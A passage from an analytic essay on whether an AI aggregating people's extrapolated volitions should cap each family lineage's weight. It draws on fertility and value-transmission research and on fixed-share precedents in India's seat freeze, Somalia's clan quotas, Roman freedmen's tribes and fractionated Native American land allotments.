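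### How large families compound

Groups of families can reach such numbers within a few generations. Suppose a million couples have eight children each, and their descendants marry one another and have equally large families. Each generation is four times the size of the last, so the 2 million founders have 8 million children, 32 million grandchildren, and 512 million descendants in the fourth generation. If all of them keep the founders' values and the rest of the world only replaces itself, those values get about 6% of the weight.

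Now suppose that half the children in each generation give up the founders' values. The number who keep them only doubles each time and reaches 32 million, or 0.4% of the weight. In general, if each couple has $b$ children and a fraction $r$ of them keep the values, each generation multiplies the number of people with those values by

$$\frac{b\,r}{2}$$

A group that keeps half its children therefore needs four per couple just to maintain its numbers.

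A cap would more than cancel the influence this group gains from its extra births. Suppose the people who leave marry each other and have two children per couple, none of whom return. After four generations, the 32 million people who share the founders' values have 60 million relatives who don't. Under a fixed share, all 92 million divide the founders' two million units. The table shows how much weight the founders' values would have in the fourth generation alone.

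| Rule | All children keep the values | Half keep them |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 512 million | 32 million |
| Fixed share, divided equally | 2 million | about 700,000 |
| Descent split | 2 million | 125,000 |

The last figure is so low because, in every generation, half of the remaining weight passes to children who leave. It also equals the number of people who would hold the founders' values if the group had always had two children per couple. Under the descent split, a group's influence depends on the share of its children it keeps and how many outsiders it converts, but not on how many children it has.

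### Whether children keep their parents' values

Among American adults, 56% still identify with their childhood religion and 35% have left it, according to Pew Research Center's *Why Americans Leave, Stay in Their Childhood Religion* (2025). The other 9% were raised without a religion and still have none, so about 62% of those raised in a religion have kept it. At that rate, a religion that won no converts would need about 3.3 children per couple to avoid shrinking.

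Some communities with large families gain much more influence. Amish couples in North America commonly have six or more children, and most estimates put the share of their children who join the church as adults at 85% or higher. The Young Center at Elizabethtown College estimates that the Amish population grew from about 178,000 in 2000 to about 400,000 in 2024. If it kept doubling every 20 years or so, the Amish would have 1% of the weight in about 160 years. Growth like this may not last. The Hutterites, a related group, averaged about ten children per married woman in the mid-twentieth century, but that average later fell by about half.

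Parents also pass on their politics, though researchers disagree about how often. Jennings, Stoker and Bowers (2009) used surveys of Americans who finished high school in 1965, their parents, and later their own children. They found that children were more likely to adopt their parents' views if the family was politically active and the parents' views stayed consistent. Pew Research Center's *Most U.S. parents pass along their religion and politics to their children*, which draws on three surveys from 2015 to 2022, finds similarly high rates for religion and politics. PsyPost's *Most parents do not successfully transmit their political values to their children* describes a study that found most parents fail to pass on their political values. That study relied mainly on data from the 1970s, 1980s and 2000s, and Hatemi, one of the researchers, noted that few studies question both parents and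 children.

How much influence large families gain may depend partly on the children's age. Twin studies estimate how much genes and upbringing contribute to a trait by comparing identical twins with fraternal twins, who share only about half of the genes that vary between people. *Genetic and environmental transmission of political attitudes* (2009) found that the family environment was important in adolescence, while genes had a sizeable influence on people in their early twenties who had left home. Parents would then have less control over their children's views once the children were adults, but the children could still resemble them because of shared genes.

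*Genes, Culture and Conservatism* reports that earlier twin research put the heritability of conservatism at 0.65 for men and 0.45 for women, and at 0.56 for twins who grew up apart. Heritability is the fraction of the variation in a trait that genetic differences between people account for. These figures can't be used as $r$, because a heritability of 0.5 doesn't mean that a child has an even chance of agreeing with its parents.

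Comparing adoptive and biological families helps to separate the effects of genes from those of upbringing. *Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes* examined 394 such families whose children were over 30. It found that both parents had influenced their children through genes and in other ways for most of the seven political attitudes measured. At least some of the effects of upbringing therefore last well into adulthood.

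In *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* (2025), Kandler, Instinske and Bell studied 1,440 German twin families. They found that parents influenced their children's authoritarianism, which includes a preference for order and established conventions, through both genes and upbringing. Upbringing had a negligible influence on social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups ranking above others. The researchers expected genes to become more important between the ages of about 15 and 27, but found no significant change. Spouses tended to resemble each other in both attitudes, so many children had two parents who leaned the same way.

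### What a cap would have changed in the United States

Vogl and Freese (2020), in *Differential fertility makes society more conservative on family values*, come close to estimating the effect of a cap, although they were studying something else. They recalculated survey results on abortion and same-sex marriage as if each set of siblings counted once, so an only child kept full weight and someone from a family of four children got a quarter of that. The sample was 12,017 American adults over 25, surveyed between 2004 and 2018.

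If $\eta_k$ is the fraction of people who come from families with $k$ children, the recalculated fraction is

$$\tilde{\eta}_k = \frac{\eta_k / k}{\sum_j \eta_j / j}$$

A fixed share for each couple would do this after one generation, once the parents had died. The main difference is that a couple without children would have no weight.

Counting families instead of people lowered opposition to abortion on request from 57% to 53%, and opposition to same-sex marriage from 41% to 38%. The majority stayed on the same side on both issues. By 2018, family size accounted for 7.9 million of the 54.8 million opponents of same-sex marriage. Opposition had fallen from 58% to 25% over the previous 14 years, a drop roughly ten times as large as the effect of family size.

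The effect also depends heavily on the issue. Conservative views on taxes and spending, immigration and guns had weaker links with family size, and some were more common among people from smaller families. People were 1.5 percentage points less likely to identify as Republicans for each additional sibling they had. Vogl and Freese attribute this to race, because Black Americans had two more siblings than white Americans on average and most identified as Democrats. A cap would therefore have reduced opposition to abortion, but it would also have slightly helped the Republican Party by giving Black Americans less weight.

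Vogl and Freese caution that their calculation holds everyone's opinions constant. Parents with fewer children might raise them differently, and people's views may depend on how common those views already are. These effects could make the real result of a cap larger or smaller than they calculated.

The United States is also only a small part of the extrapolation base. *Demography leads to more conservative European societies* (Fieder and Huber) argues that family size is shifting opinion in a similar direction in Europe. The pattern is less clear worldwide. *Political Attitude and Fertility* (Fieder and Huber, 2018) found that people at both political extremes, especially the right, had more children on average than people in the middle, but the results were inconsistent across countries. A cap on the whole world's families might therefore favor no single political side.

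### Values after extrapolation

All of these surveys measure what people think now, and many inherited values might not survive extrapolation. Suppose a community opposes a practice because it believes God forbids it. The AI would work out what believers and unbelievers would each think if they had the same knowledge, so they would presumably end up agreeing about whether God exists. In that case, a family that had taught ten children one answer would gain no influence from having done so.

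Self-knowledge could have a similar effect. In an example from Arbital, someone wants to outlaw green shoes and is sure that this comes from kindness. If they could see their own emotions clearly, they might find a lot of bitterness toward people who wear green shoes, and change their mind.

When Vogl and Freese adjusted for education, the link between family size and opposition to abortion shrank by about 42%, and the link with opposition to same-sex marriage by about a third. Adjusting for religiosity as well removed most of both links. If extra knowledge worked like extra schooling, extrapolation would weaken the advantage of large families, and these results give a rough idea of how much. But these are only associations, and people who stay in school may have differed from others to begin with.

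Basic preferences could survive extrapolation better than beliefs. Someone who cares deeply about order and tradition could still care about them after learning every relevant fact. If genes influence such preferences, a founder's descendants might share some of his extrapolated values even after leaving his church. Anyone designing children for loyalty would try to instill such preferences rather than false beliefs, which extrapolation would correct.

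A cap can change the result only where people still disagree after extrapolation. If they agree about nearly everything, a large family's numbers give it little extra influence for a cap to remove. Nobody knows how much disagreement would remain, and that uncertainty doesn't clearly favor either rule.

### One parent with hundreds of children

Moulay Ismail, who ruled Morocco from 1672 to 1727, reputedly had more than 800 children. In 2023, a Dutch court ordered a sperm donor to stop donating after he had fathered at least 550. If every person has equal weight, 550 children have about 0.000007% of the total, and it would take about 150,000 such donors to reach 1%. Most donor children grow up in other people's homes, so they have little reason to support a cause their biological father cares about.

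At least one man with many children may have wanted them for their votes. In 2014, Thai police found nine babies in a Bangkok apartment whose father, a wealthy young Japanese man, had hired surrogates to carry them. The founder of a surrogacy agency he had used told reporters that the man wanted 10 to 15 babies a year and hoped their votes would help him win elections. A Thai court later gave him custody of 13 children. Even if he had fathered 15 a year for fifty years, he would have had only 750 children.

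Technology may eventually remove one limit on family size, the supply of eggs. Researchers have turned mouse body cells into eggs and bred live pups from them, and in 2023 a Japanese team did this with cells from male mice. Human eggs are much harder to make. In 2025, a team at Oregon Health & Science University moved the nuclei of human skin cells into donated eggs whose own nuclei they had removed, then prompted the eggs to discard half of their chromosomes. They made 82 eggs this way and fertilized them. About 9% developed for six days, and the embryos had abnormal chromosomes. The team expected clinical trials to be at least a decade of research away. Their method also uses up a donated egg each time, so it wouldn't provide an unlimited supply. Growing eggs entirely from stem cells might, but by 2025 no team had reported doing this with human cells.

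A founder with unlimited eggs would still need women to carry the pregnancies. Women give birth to about 130 million babies a year worldwide, so having 83 million children would take nearly two thirds of a year's pregnancies. At $100,000 each, a low price for surrogacy in the United States, the pregnancies would cost $8.3 trillion, and someone would still have to raise the children.

Cheap eggs could be more useful to a founder for selecting among embryos than for having more children. He could make hundreds of embryos and keep the few that seemed most likely to share his dispositions, which would raise $r$ and leave $b$ unchanged. Genetic tests can't yet predict attitudes well enough for this to work reliably. If the tests improved, moderately large families could gain influence much faster than they do now.

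### What extra weight buys

Under majority rule, a group changes the result only if it is larger than the other side's lead. Suppose everyone else splits 51% to 49% against the million couples' cause. The lead is 164 million, so 512 million descendants would overturn it and 32 million would not. If everyone else split 60% to 40%, neither group would be large enough.

Small groups would matter far more if other people's opinions were independent. If $N$ other people each voted by tossing a coin, a group of $n$ who voted together would win with a probability of about

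$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{n}{\sqrt{N}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 8.2 billion others, a hundred children would raise the chance of winning from 50% to only 50.04%, but a group of 181,000, about 0.002% of the population, would win 98% of the time. In practice, people read the same newspapers and talk to each other, so the lead is usually much larger than coin tosses would produce. A large family's chance of deciding a real vote is therefore much smaller than the formula suggests.

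Bargaining helps small groups in a different way. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model, which he designed for combining moral theories, each theory has delegates who can use most of their limited influence on the questions they care about most. If the AI combined people's volitions like this, a family with 1% of the weight could give up its influence on almost everything else to win on a single issue.

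The result also depends on what happens if the bargaining fails. In Bostrom's original version, one participant, chosen at random, then becomes dictator. A 2023 note on Arbital credits Thomas Cederborg with showing why this is dangerous. Suppose some people sincerely want everyone else to suffer, and could make life $h$ times as bad for the others as a friendly dictator would make it good. If these people have a fraction $w$ of the weight, the others expect to be worse off than if they got nothing at all when

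$$(1-w) - wh < 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad w > \frac{1}{1+h}$$

With $h = 100$, just under 1% of people, or about 82 million, would be enough to demand all the world's resources in return for doing no harm, and the others would do better to accept. If $h$ were a million, about 8,200 people would be enough.

A cap would stop one founder from creating those 8,200 people and giving each a full unit of weight, but it would not limit 8,200 unrelated people who felt the same way. Yudkowsky agreed that this was reason enough not to use a random dictator as the starting point. Changing the bargaining rule would protect people from both groups.

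Under CEV, a few strong preferences can outweigh many weak ones, so Arbital argues that vegans shouldn't need to take control of the AI to protect animals. Few people would gain much from hurting animals in a world with a superintelligent AI, so even a small group that strongly objected should be able to prevent it.

A large family that cares strongly about something nobody else minds may get its way even without its extra members. If most people strongly oppose what it wants, even 6% of the weight may achieve little. Numbers matter most when the two sides are similar in size and in how strongly they care, or when the family wants to block something. If the AI acted only on wishes with 95% support, the 512 million descendants could veto any wish by themselves, but under a cap their two million units would be far too few to do so.

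A rule that counts the strength of people's wishes also lets a founder gain influence by creating people who care more intensely. A cap on weight wouldn't stop this if the AI multiplied each person's weight by the strength of their wishes. To prevent it, the designers would have to give each unit of weight the same budget of influence, as the parliamentary model does.

### Ways around a cap

If each person has a fixed share of weight to pass on, a movement could gain influence by buying shares that would otherwise go unused. A childless man of eighty, for example, has a unit of weight that will disappear when he dies. A movement could pay a thousand people like him to register as the parents of its children, who would inherit their weight, while the movement's own families kept all of theirs. The rule that weight comes from whoever decided to create a child would forbid this, but enforcing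 it would require someone to discover the deal.

The AI may be good at finding such deals, since extrapolating people's volitions would presumably require knowing a lot about their minds and pasts. It would have more trouble finding deals between people who had since died. A human agency keeping the register before the AI existed would miss many more deals than the AI would.

Hiding genetic parentage would be much less effective. A child gets about half its DNA from each parent, and investigators already identify people through the DNA of distant cousins. If a man secretly fathered a hundred children, the AI would probably identify them as his.

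He would do better to commission children from strangers' eggs and sperm and pay for them through a chain of companies. He could also ask a thousand followers to commission one child each, so that no single sponsor stood out. But then the weight would come from the followers, who really did decide to have the children, and the movement's total would still be a thousand units. A cap works well against a plan whose participants all have their own weight to lose, but badly when they are hired strangers who don't care about theirs.

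The cap does not limit influence gained through conversion. Suppose a couple raises four children in their faith and two of them stay. Under headcount weighting, the faith gains two supporters, as many as it would by converting two neighbors. Under the descent split, the children add no weight, but each converted neighbor still brings their full weight. A movement seeking influence would therefore put more effort into missionary work and less into large families.

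The movement would also seek out only children as converts, because once both sets of parents have died, converting an only child adds as much weight as converting all ten children of a large family. More slowly, it could encourage its young people to marry only children and raise their children in the faith. Those children would then inherit the weight of both families.

It isn't clear that designers should try to prevent conversion. If good arguments change someone's mind, CEV should count the new view. If pressure or false claims changed it, extrapolation might well change it back. A movement could still gain from converts who would never otherwise have met its ideas and who still hold those ideas after reflection, but so could any successful political party.

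### Gaining from having fewer relatives

A fixed share also gives relatives a reason to want the family to be smaller. If $n$ members divide one unit equally, each death raises every survivor's weight by

$$\frac{1}{n-1} - \frac{1}{n} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}$$

The survivor in a family of two gains half a unit, while each survivor in a family of ten gains only a ninetieth.

Even a whole unit is only about one part in 8.2 billion, so very few people would kill a cousin for it. Most legal systems already deal with larger stakes by stopping a killer from inheriting from the victim, and the AI could similarly give a murdered person's weight to other families. But this wouldn't cover neglect. Arbital would count frozen cryonics patients if someone could revive them, so a family would gain weight if it stopped paying to keep a grandfather frozen.

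Arguments within families seem more likely than killings. Adult children might object when their father starts a second family, because each new half-sibling would reduce their weight. Parents might leave a baby off the register to protect the weight of its older siblings. Headcount weighting would not create these motives, because a family's total rises with each birth.

For most couples, both these changes in weight and the influence they would gain under headcount weighting would be far too small to affect whether they had another child. A cap would therefore remove a motive that hardly any ordinary parents have. Governments and movements consider the combined effect of many births, and a cap would remove their reason to promote births to gain influence. But it would also give them a new reason to disown people. In the example of the million couples, the 32 million people who keep the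 founders' values have only about 700,000 of the two million units. They would have all two million if they could remove their 60 million dissenting relatives from the register.

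## What happened where groups held fixed shares

No country has given each family a fixed share of the vote, so nobody has seen whether relatives would disown each other or sell their unused shares. But governments have given fixed shares to regions, clans and freed slaves, and heirs have divided fixed amounts of land. In all these cases, a group's total stayed the same even if the group grew.

### India's frozen seats

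India's constitution allocates seats in the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, to states in proportion to their population. In 1976, Parliament froze each state's number of seats at the level based on the 1971 census. The freeze was to last until the first census after 2000, and a later amendment extended it to the first census after 2026. According to the statement of reasons for that amendment, *The Constitution (Eighty Fourth Amendment) Act, 2002* (2002), the original purpose was to promote family planning. Without the freeze, a state that cut its birth rate would have lost seats to states that hadn't.

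Surya and Sriram (2026), in *Issues for Consideration*, list every state's population in 2011, the year of the latest published census. They also estimate how many seats each state would have if Parliament reallocated them and kept the house at about its present size.

| State | Population in 2011 | Seats now | People per seat | Seats if reallocated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajasthan | 68.5 million | 25 | 2.74 million | 30 |
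| Bihar | 104.1 million | 40 | 2.60 million | 46 |
| Uttar Pradesh | 199.8 million | 80 | 2.50 million | 89 |
| Tamil Nadu | 72.1 million | 39 | 1.85 million | 32 |
| Kerala | 33.4 million | 20 | 1.67 million | 15 |

A person in Kerala therefore counts about 1.64 times as much as a person in Rajasthan. Both states had a little over a million people per seat in 1971, so nearly all of this gap opened during the freeze. The gap is likely to widen. According to Hindustan Times' *What will 2051 look like in terms of population?*, the Hindi belt, a group of mostly northern states, had 1.64 times the South's population in 1971 and 2.17 times in 2011. Official projections put the ratio at 2.63 in 2036. If people in the two regions had equal weight in 1971, a southerner would count about 1.6 times as much as someone in the Hindi belt by 2036.

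It is hard to tell whether the freeze lowered birth rates. Kerala's birth rate was already falling before 1976, and Rajasthan's population grew 2.7-fold between 1971 and 2011 under the same rule. The freeze removed a penalty on state governments, but couples decide how many children to have, and the freeze didn't reward them for having fewer.

There is better evidence that politicians encourage births when they expect seats to follow population. In March 2025, with the freeze due to end, Tamil Nadu's chief minister, M. K. Stalin, told newlyweds not to delay having children, because the state could lose seats if its population was smaller. Mohan (2025), in *Southern states reject population formula, seek GDP-based representation*, reports that the chief minister of Andhra Pradesh had urged young couples to have more children too, though he was also worried about the state's low fertility.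 A lineage cap is meant to remove this motive, which surfaced once people thought the freeze was about to end.

Leaders from several states met that month to demand another 25 years of the freeze. They argued that returning to seats based on population would punish the states that had controlled their population growth. Telangana's chief minister wanted to go further and raise the five southern states' share of seats from 24% to 33%, to match their contribution to the economy. The rich woman in the Arbital comment would favor much the same rule.

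Opponents of fixed shares object that they make votes unequal. According to Law and Other Things' *Delimitation and the 1976 Settlement*, the standard deviation between states in people per representative rose from about 379,000 in 1971 to about 813,000. In April 2026, the government proposed enlarging the house and making seats proportional to population again, which would have cut that figure to about 490,000. Most of the reduction would have come from the extra seats, since giving every state 50% more seats would cut the figure to about 542,000 without changing the relative weight of anyone's vote.

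The April bill failed because its majority, 298 votes to 230, was well short of the two-thirds it needed. A new version does give every state 50% more seats, and it extends the freeze on states' shares "until the year 2051" (Hindustan Times, *Centre’s delimitation plan*, 2026). The lower house passed it by 363 votes to 166 on 1 December 2026, and the upper house by 177 to 65 two days later (Outlook India, *Delimitation Bill Passes Rajya Sabha 177-65*, 2026). At least half of the state legislatures must still ratify it, which The Straits Times' *More MPs, new electoral map* (2026) treats as a formality because the government's alliance controls enough of them.

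The government needed votes from parties in states that the freeze protects. Its coalition had 150 to 154 of the 163 votes required in the upper house, according to Mint's *Rajya Sabha passes Delimitation Bill with 177 votes in favour* (2026). Stalin's party supported the bill after he got a written commitment that Tamil Nadu would keep its 7.18% of the seats.

A freeze that Parliament introduced for about 25 years may therefore last for 75. The states with extra weight can use it to defend that weight, and the same could happen with a lineage cap. If an AI let people revise the cap by a weighted vote, each member of a small family would have more say than each member of a large one over whether to keep it.

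The freeze also doesn't stop large families from gaining influence within a state. If a couple in Kerala has twelve children, the state gains twelve voters but no seats, so the loss of influence is spread across 33 million other people in Kerala. The couple's children lose almost nothing, and the family gains as much influence relative to its neighbors as it would without the freeze.

### A penalty for parents

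Several Indian states have also tried to discourage large families by penalizing the parents. In 1994, Haryana barred anyone with more than two living children from serving on village and district councils, but exempted people whose extra children were born before the law or during its first year.

More than two hundred people challenged the rule, and the Supreme Court upheld it in *Javed v. State of Haryana* (2003). The judges held that the right to run for these councils came from statute, so a legislature could attach conditions to it, and that slowing population growth was a legitimate aim. Some challengers argued that the rule violated Muslims' religious freedom, because Muslim law allowed a man up to four wives and children with each. The court rejected this argument because Muslim law permitted large families but did not require them.

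Other parents had given a child up for adoption and claimed that this brought them back within the limit. The court disagreed because they had still had a third child. A register that deducted a child's weight from that of whoever decided to create the child would also count the child against these parents after the adoption.

Under the two-child rule, the third child would grow up with the same vote as anyone else and could run for the council. This avoids punishing children for their parents' choice, but it barely limits a family's influence, because the parents and all their children could still vote. Even a harsher version that took away the parents' weight would have little effect in the ten-family example. The family with twenty children would lose two of its 22 units, and its share of the total would fall from 37.9% to 35.7%.

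The rule also encouraged people to hide their children. Nirmala Buch, a former civil servant who led a study of its effects in five states, found that some men had deserted their wives or denied that a child was theirs. Families had given children away and tampered with birth records, and some women had had abortions after learning that the fetus was female. The economists S. Anukriti and Abhishek Chakravarty found that such rules reduced births but also raised the proportion of boys in upper-caste families whose first child was a girl. If people hid children to stay eligible for a village council seat, some parents might well hide births from a lineage register too.

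Haryana repealed its rule in 2006, around the time that Madhya Pradesh, Himachal Pradesh and Chhattisgarh dropped theirs. Andhra Pradesh, whose government had come to want more births, followed in 2024, and Telangana's cabinet decided to repeal its rule in October 2025. Governments can easily undo a penalty for parents when they change their minds about population, but a register of founders' shares would be much harder to undo, because every birth after the base date would already have changed somebody's weight.

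### Somalia's clan quotas

Somalia's central government collapsed in 1991, and armed groups, many of them drawn from particular clans, fought over the country. At later peace talks, delegates agreed on the 4.5 formula. It gives one share of power to each of four large clan families, the Darod, Dir, Hawiye and Rahanweyn, and half a share to all other groups combined. The lower house of parliament has 275 members, and Axadle's *What Is the 4.5 System?* gives the division as 61 seats for each large clan family and 31 for the rest. The formula was meant to be temporary and to assure every clan that no other clan could seize the state again.

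Somalia's allocation of seats by clan is the closest of these arrangements to a fixed lineage share. Somalis trace clan membership through their fathers, so each person belongs to one clan family, and a clan family keeps its 61 seats however many children its members have. But small or weak groups have sometimes joined a stronger clan and claimed its ancestry, a practice called *sheegad*. A lineage cap would face similar claims, although DNA tests would expose many of them.

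Nobody knows how unequally the formula weights individual Somalis, because the clans negotiated the shares without a reliable census. The groups in the last category have about 11% of the seats. If they make up a fifth of the population, each of their members counts about half as much as a member of a large clan family. Axadle reports that many people see the half share as a mark of second-class citizenship. This grievance comes more from the starting shares than from the rule that shares don't grow, so designers could avoid it by giving every living person one unit on the base date.

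Ordinary Somalis also had little control over how their clan used its share. In the 2016 election, 135 clan elders chose 14,025 delegates, 51 for each of the 275 seats in parliament. The delegates elected the members of parliament, who then elected the president. When a group holds a share, someone has to decide how to use it, and the people who decide gain power over the rest of the group. CEV could avoid this, since the AI would extrapolate each member of a lineage separately and wouldn't need an elder to report what the family wants.

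Supporters say the formula made it possible to rebuild a parliament and elect presidents peacefully. That is plausible, but the formula's effects are hard to separate from those of foreign troops and aid. War with the Islamist group al-Shabaab continued throughout.

The government is now trying to replace the system with direct elections. President Hassan Sheikh Mohamud said in September 2026 that the country had already moved beyond clan-based power sharing, according to Shabelle Media Network's *Somalia Has Moved Beyond Clan-Based Power Sharing, Hassan Sheikh Says* (2026). This was premature, since the law to introduce direct elections was still a draft when his cabinet approved it on 24 November, according to Radio Generation's *Somalia Cabinet approves changes to election laws, introduces closed-list system*. Under the draft, citizens would vote directly for local councils, state assemblies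 and both houses of parliament, but elected bodies would still choose the president. Voters would pick a party, and its seats would go to candidates in an order the party had set, so party leaders could still balance their lists by clan.

By 25 November, Parliament hadn't voted on the draft, and two member states, Puntland and Jubaland, rejected the whole process. The Rio Times' *Somalia’s Cabinet Backs Party-List Voting* (2026) reports that on 5 November the Supreme Court ruled that the terms of Parliament and the president had expired, and struck down the March constitutional changes that had extended them. The court gave the parties until 5 December to agree on how to hold elections. The electoral commission had scheduled the parliamentary vote for 15 April 2027.

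According to allAfrica's *Somalia Pushes Ahead With Controversial Regional Elections Despite Opponent Boycott* (2026), opponents accuse the president of using the reform to sideline rivals, and they boycotted regional elections that the government went ahead with. They don't necessarily object to equal votes. Direct elections will make a clan's influence depend on how many of its members register and vote. This gives clans a new reason to want more members, and it makes control of the electoral commission much more valuable than it was under 4.5, when it mattered little who counted the population.

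### Freed slaves in four Roman tribes

In the Roman Republic, when a citizen formally freed a slave, the slave usually became a citizen too. Freed slaves owed their former master loyalty and often labor, so a rich man could in effect create voters who depended on him. This is the nearest historical parallel to Dr. Evil's archive.

The Romans passed laws and elected many officials in an assembly of 35 voting districts, called tribes although their members weren't related. Each tribe had one vote, decided by a majority of its members present. Four tribes were for the city of Rome and 31 for the countryside. For much of the Republic, the censors, who kept the list of citizens, put most freedmen into the four urban tribes. Those freedmen could control at most four of the 35 votes, or about 11%, no matter how many slaves were freed, and a majority required 18.

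The cap mattered because attendance was uneven. Citizens had to vote in person in Rome, and few members of the more distant rural tribes made the journey. Freedmen mostly lived in the city, so if the censors had spread them over all the tribes, a few hundred in each might have outvoted the farmers who turned up. The historian Appian reports that the dictator Sulla freed more than 10,000 young slaves of his dead enemies around 81 BC, gave them citizenship and his family name, and so had thousands of supporters ready to obey him. Spread evenly, they would have added about 286 voters to every tribe. They were still useful to Sulla with their votes capped, because politics in Rome at the time also depended on who could bring supporters onto the streets.

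Roman politicians fought over the rule for centuries. According to the historian Livy, a censor spread the city's poor across all the tribes in 312 BC, and his successors moved them back into the four urban ones in 304. Around 168 BC, the censor Tiberius Gracchus wanted to take the vote from freedmen altogether. His colleague objected, and they compromised by putting most freedmen into a single urban tribe chosen by lot, where they could control at most one vote in 35. They exempted some freedmen who had a young son or owned valuable land in the countryside. Later politicians proposed to distribute freedmen among all the tribes, partly to win their support. One of them, Gaius Manilius, got such a law passed at the end of 67 BC, and the Senate annulled it almost at once.

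It isn't clear how far the Romans meant the rule to stop masters from creating voters they could control. Some probably did fear that great men would use their freedmen's votes, but many also looked down on former slaves and the urban poor in general. If the rule was meant to restrain masters, it was poorly designed. A man who freed a thousand slaves kept the full weight of his own vote in a rural tribe, while the freeborn citizens in the urban tribes had to share their four votes with his freedmen. Under a lineage cap, he would have had to share his own voting weight with his freedmen.

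The restriction seems to have applied to only one generation of a family. The evidence is thin, but the freeborn sons of freedmen could apparently join rural tribes by the later Republic. The whole system lost its importance after AD 14, when the emperor Tiberius moved elections to the Senate.

### Land divided among heirs

Native American land allotments show what happens when a family divides a fixed amount over several generations, though they involved land rather than votes. From 1887, Congress broke up many reservations into private plots to make Native Americans into landowning farmers, and it opened much of the remaining land to settlers. Under an 1889 law for the Sioux, each male head of household received 320 acres and most other individuals received 160. People born later had to inherit their land, as people born after the base date would have to inherit their weight.

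The government held the plots in trust, and owners often couldn't sell or physically divide them. When an owner died, each heir received a fraction of the whole plot, and the heirs' own heirs received fractions of those fractions. In its opinion in *Hodel v. Irving* (1987), the US Supreme Court described the result on one 40-acre plot, Tract 1305:

| Tract 1305 | |
|---|---|
| Number of owners | 439 |
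| Estimated value | $8,000 |
| Total income per year | $1,080 |
| Largest owner's income per year | $82.85 |
| Smallest owner's income | one cent every 177 years |
| Common denominator of the owners' fractions | 3,394,923,840,000 |
| Government's cost of administering the plot per year | $17,560 |

The largest owner's share of Tract 1305 was about 1.5 million times the smallest owner's. The descent split could produce similar fractions of each founder's unit, but few people would depend on a single founder. On the reservation that contained the tract, the average plot had 196 owners, and the average owner had a stake in 14 plots. Someone who inherits tiny fractions from many ancestors may end up with a reasonable total.

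Congress overlooked this when it tried to clean up the records. Under a 1983 law, if a stake was no more than 2% of a plot and had earned less than $100 in the past year, it went to the tribe without compensation when its owner died. The Supreme Court struck this down because the law took away the owners' right to leave their property to anyone. The Court also noted that stakes with little income could still be worth something. In one estate, the stakes that would have gone to the tribe were together worth about $2,700.

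Designers of a lineage cap might want to take the same shortcut. A person born ten generations after the base date could descend from 1,024 founders and have about a thousandth of a unit from each. If the AI ignored every fraction below 2%, that person would have no weight.

Land loses much of its usefulness when it has 439 owners, because they must agree before anyone can sell it or build on it. Weight doesn't have this problem, since an AI can add up trillionths of a unit as easily as halves. The cost of keeping the register is more worrying. The government spent 16 times as much on administering Tract 1305 as the plot earned, and it had to trace the heirs of only a few generations.

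The process has been hard to reverse. The Supreme Court struck down an amended version of the 1983 law in 1997. Under a 2004 law, a stake of less than 5% generally passes to the oldest surviving child if the owner left no will, which stops the division by disinheriting the younger children. From 2012 to 2022, the government spent about $1.7 billion buying stakes from willing owners and transferring them to tribes. Many plots still have hundreds of owners, and their stakes keep dividing.

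### Regions, clans and property in place of families

A cap on countries would be much simpler to run than a cap on families, because it needs only a population count for the base date and a record of where people live. It would also stop a government from gaining influence by campaigning for more births. But if Dr. Evil ran his trillion copies in Switzerland, which has about 9 million people, the Swiss would lose almost all of their share to the copies. They would bear the whole loss for what one resident had done, while the rest of the world would lose nothing. He would gain far more by doing the same in India, which has about 18% of the world's population, compared with Switzerland's 0.1%. A national cap could therefore limit the damage from illegal copying, but only a rule that traces the copies to him would remove his reason for making them.

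Clans are closer to the families in this proposal, since people belong to them by descent. But most of the world's people have no clan with recognized members, and Somalia's clan families are so large that one more birth hardly reduces any member's weight. If a couple in a clan family of 4 million have ten children, nearly all of the children's weight comes from strangers. With smaller units, more of the loss would fall on the parents and siblings, but the units would merge through marriage much sooner unless descent counted through only one parent.

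Inherited land is the best guide to the arithmetic of dividing weight within families, but a poor guide to how people would feel about it. Heirs know they are receiving someone else's property, while a child given a tenth of a unit of weight might believe they had a right to a whole one. India, Somalia and Rome all gave people less influence because of the group they belonged to, but none of them reduced a person's vote because of how many siblings they had.

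## Whether a cap wrongs people born into large families

Northern Ireland came closer to doing that. Until 1969, usually only householders and their spouses could vote in its local elections, so a couple with five adult children at home had two votes, the same as a couple with none. The rule affected Catholics most, because they had larger families and some councils favored Protestants when allocating public housing. Almost a quarter of the people who could vote for the Northern Irish parliament had no local vote, and civil rights marchers adopted the slogan "one man, one vote". An adult son living with his parents could gain a vote by finding a house, but a lineage cap would count anyone with siblings for less than an only child, wherever they lived.

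### Equal standing with unequal influence

Someone who favors a cap can reply that it limits only influence and doesn't imply that anyone matters less. Moral standing and influence are also distinct from the weight of a person's welfare, which is how much a particular benefit or harm to her counts in a decision.

People with the same moral status are often not entitled to the same treatment or the same say in decisions. Bostrom and Shulman give the example of choosing between a younger and an older patient for a life-saving treatment. Both have the same moral status, but it may be right to treat the younger one because she has more to gain. A six-year-old has the same moral status as her parents, and a court deciding where she should live will put her welfare first, but she has no vote.

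Children can't vote but have equal standing, so equal standing is compatible with unequal influence in some cases. But childhood is a poor model for a lineage cap, because everyone starts without a vote and gets one at about the same age, while a person with nineteen siblings would have less weight for life.

CEV also makes it hard to separate welfare from influence. In the version described on Arbital, the AI would protect someone because people in the extrapolation base would want that on reflection, and the designers wouldn't give it a separate list of whose welfare counts. A person's own weight therefore helps protect her. Animals have no weight and would depend entirely on people's goodwill, and a person with a tenth of a unit would depend on it more than a person with a whole unit. The difference in weight matters little if nearly everyone wants her to do well, but it could matter a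 lot where her interests conflict with other people's.

### The twentieth child

In the ten-family example, once the parents have died, the descent split gives each of the twenty siblings a tenth of a unit and each child from a two-child family a whole unit. The parents of the twenty also had their weight reduced, but they at least chose to have that many children, while the youngest sibling had no say in who her parents were or how many siblings she had. She loses as much weight as a sibling who shares all her parents' views, even if she rejects everything they believe. She can do nothing to restore it, and her own children will inherit the loss.

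Most governments have accepted, at least on paper, that birth is a bad reason to give someone less of a say. States that ratify the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966) promise their citizens "universal and equal suffrage" without distinctions based on birth, among other grounds, and promise to protect children without discrimination by birth. The UN's *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966) also calls for children to be protected without discrimination "for reasons of parentage".

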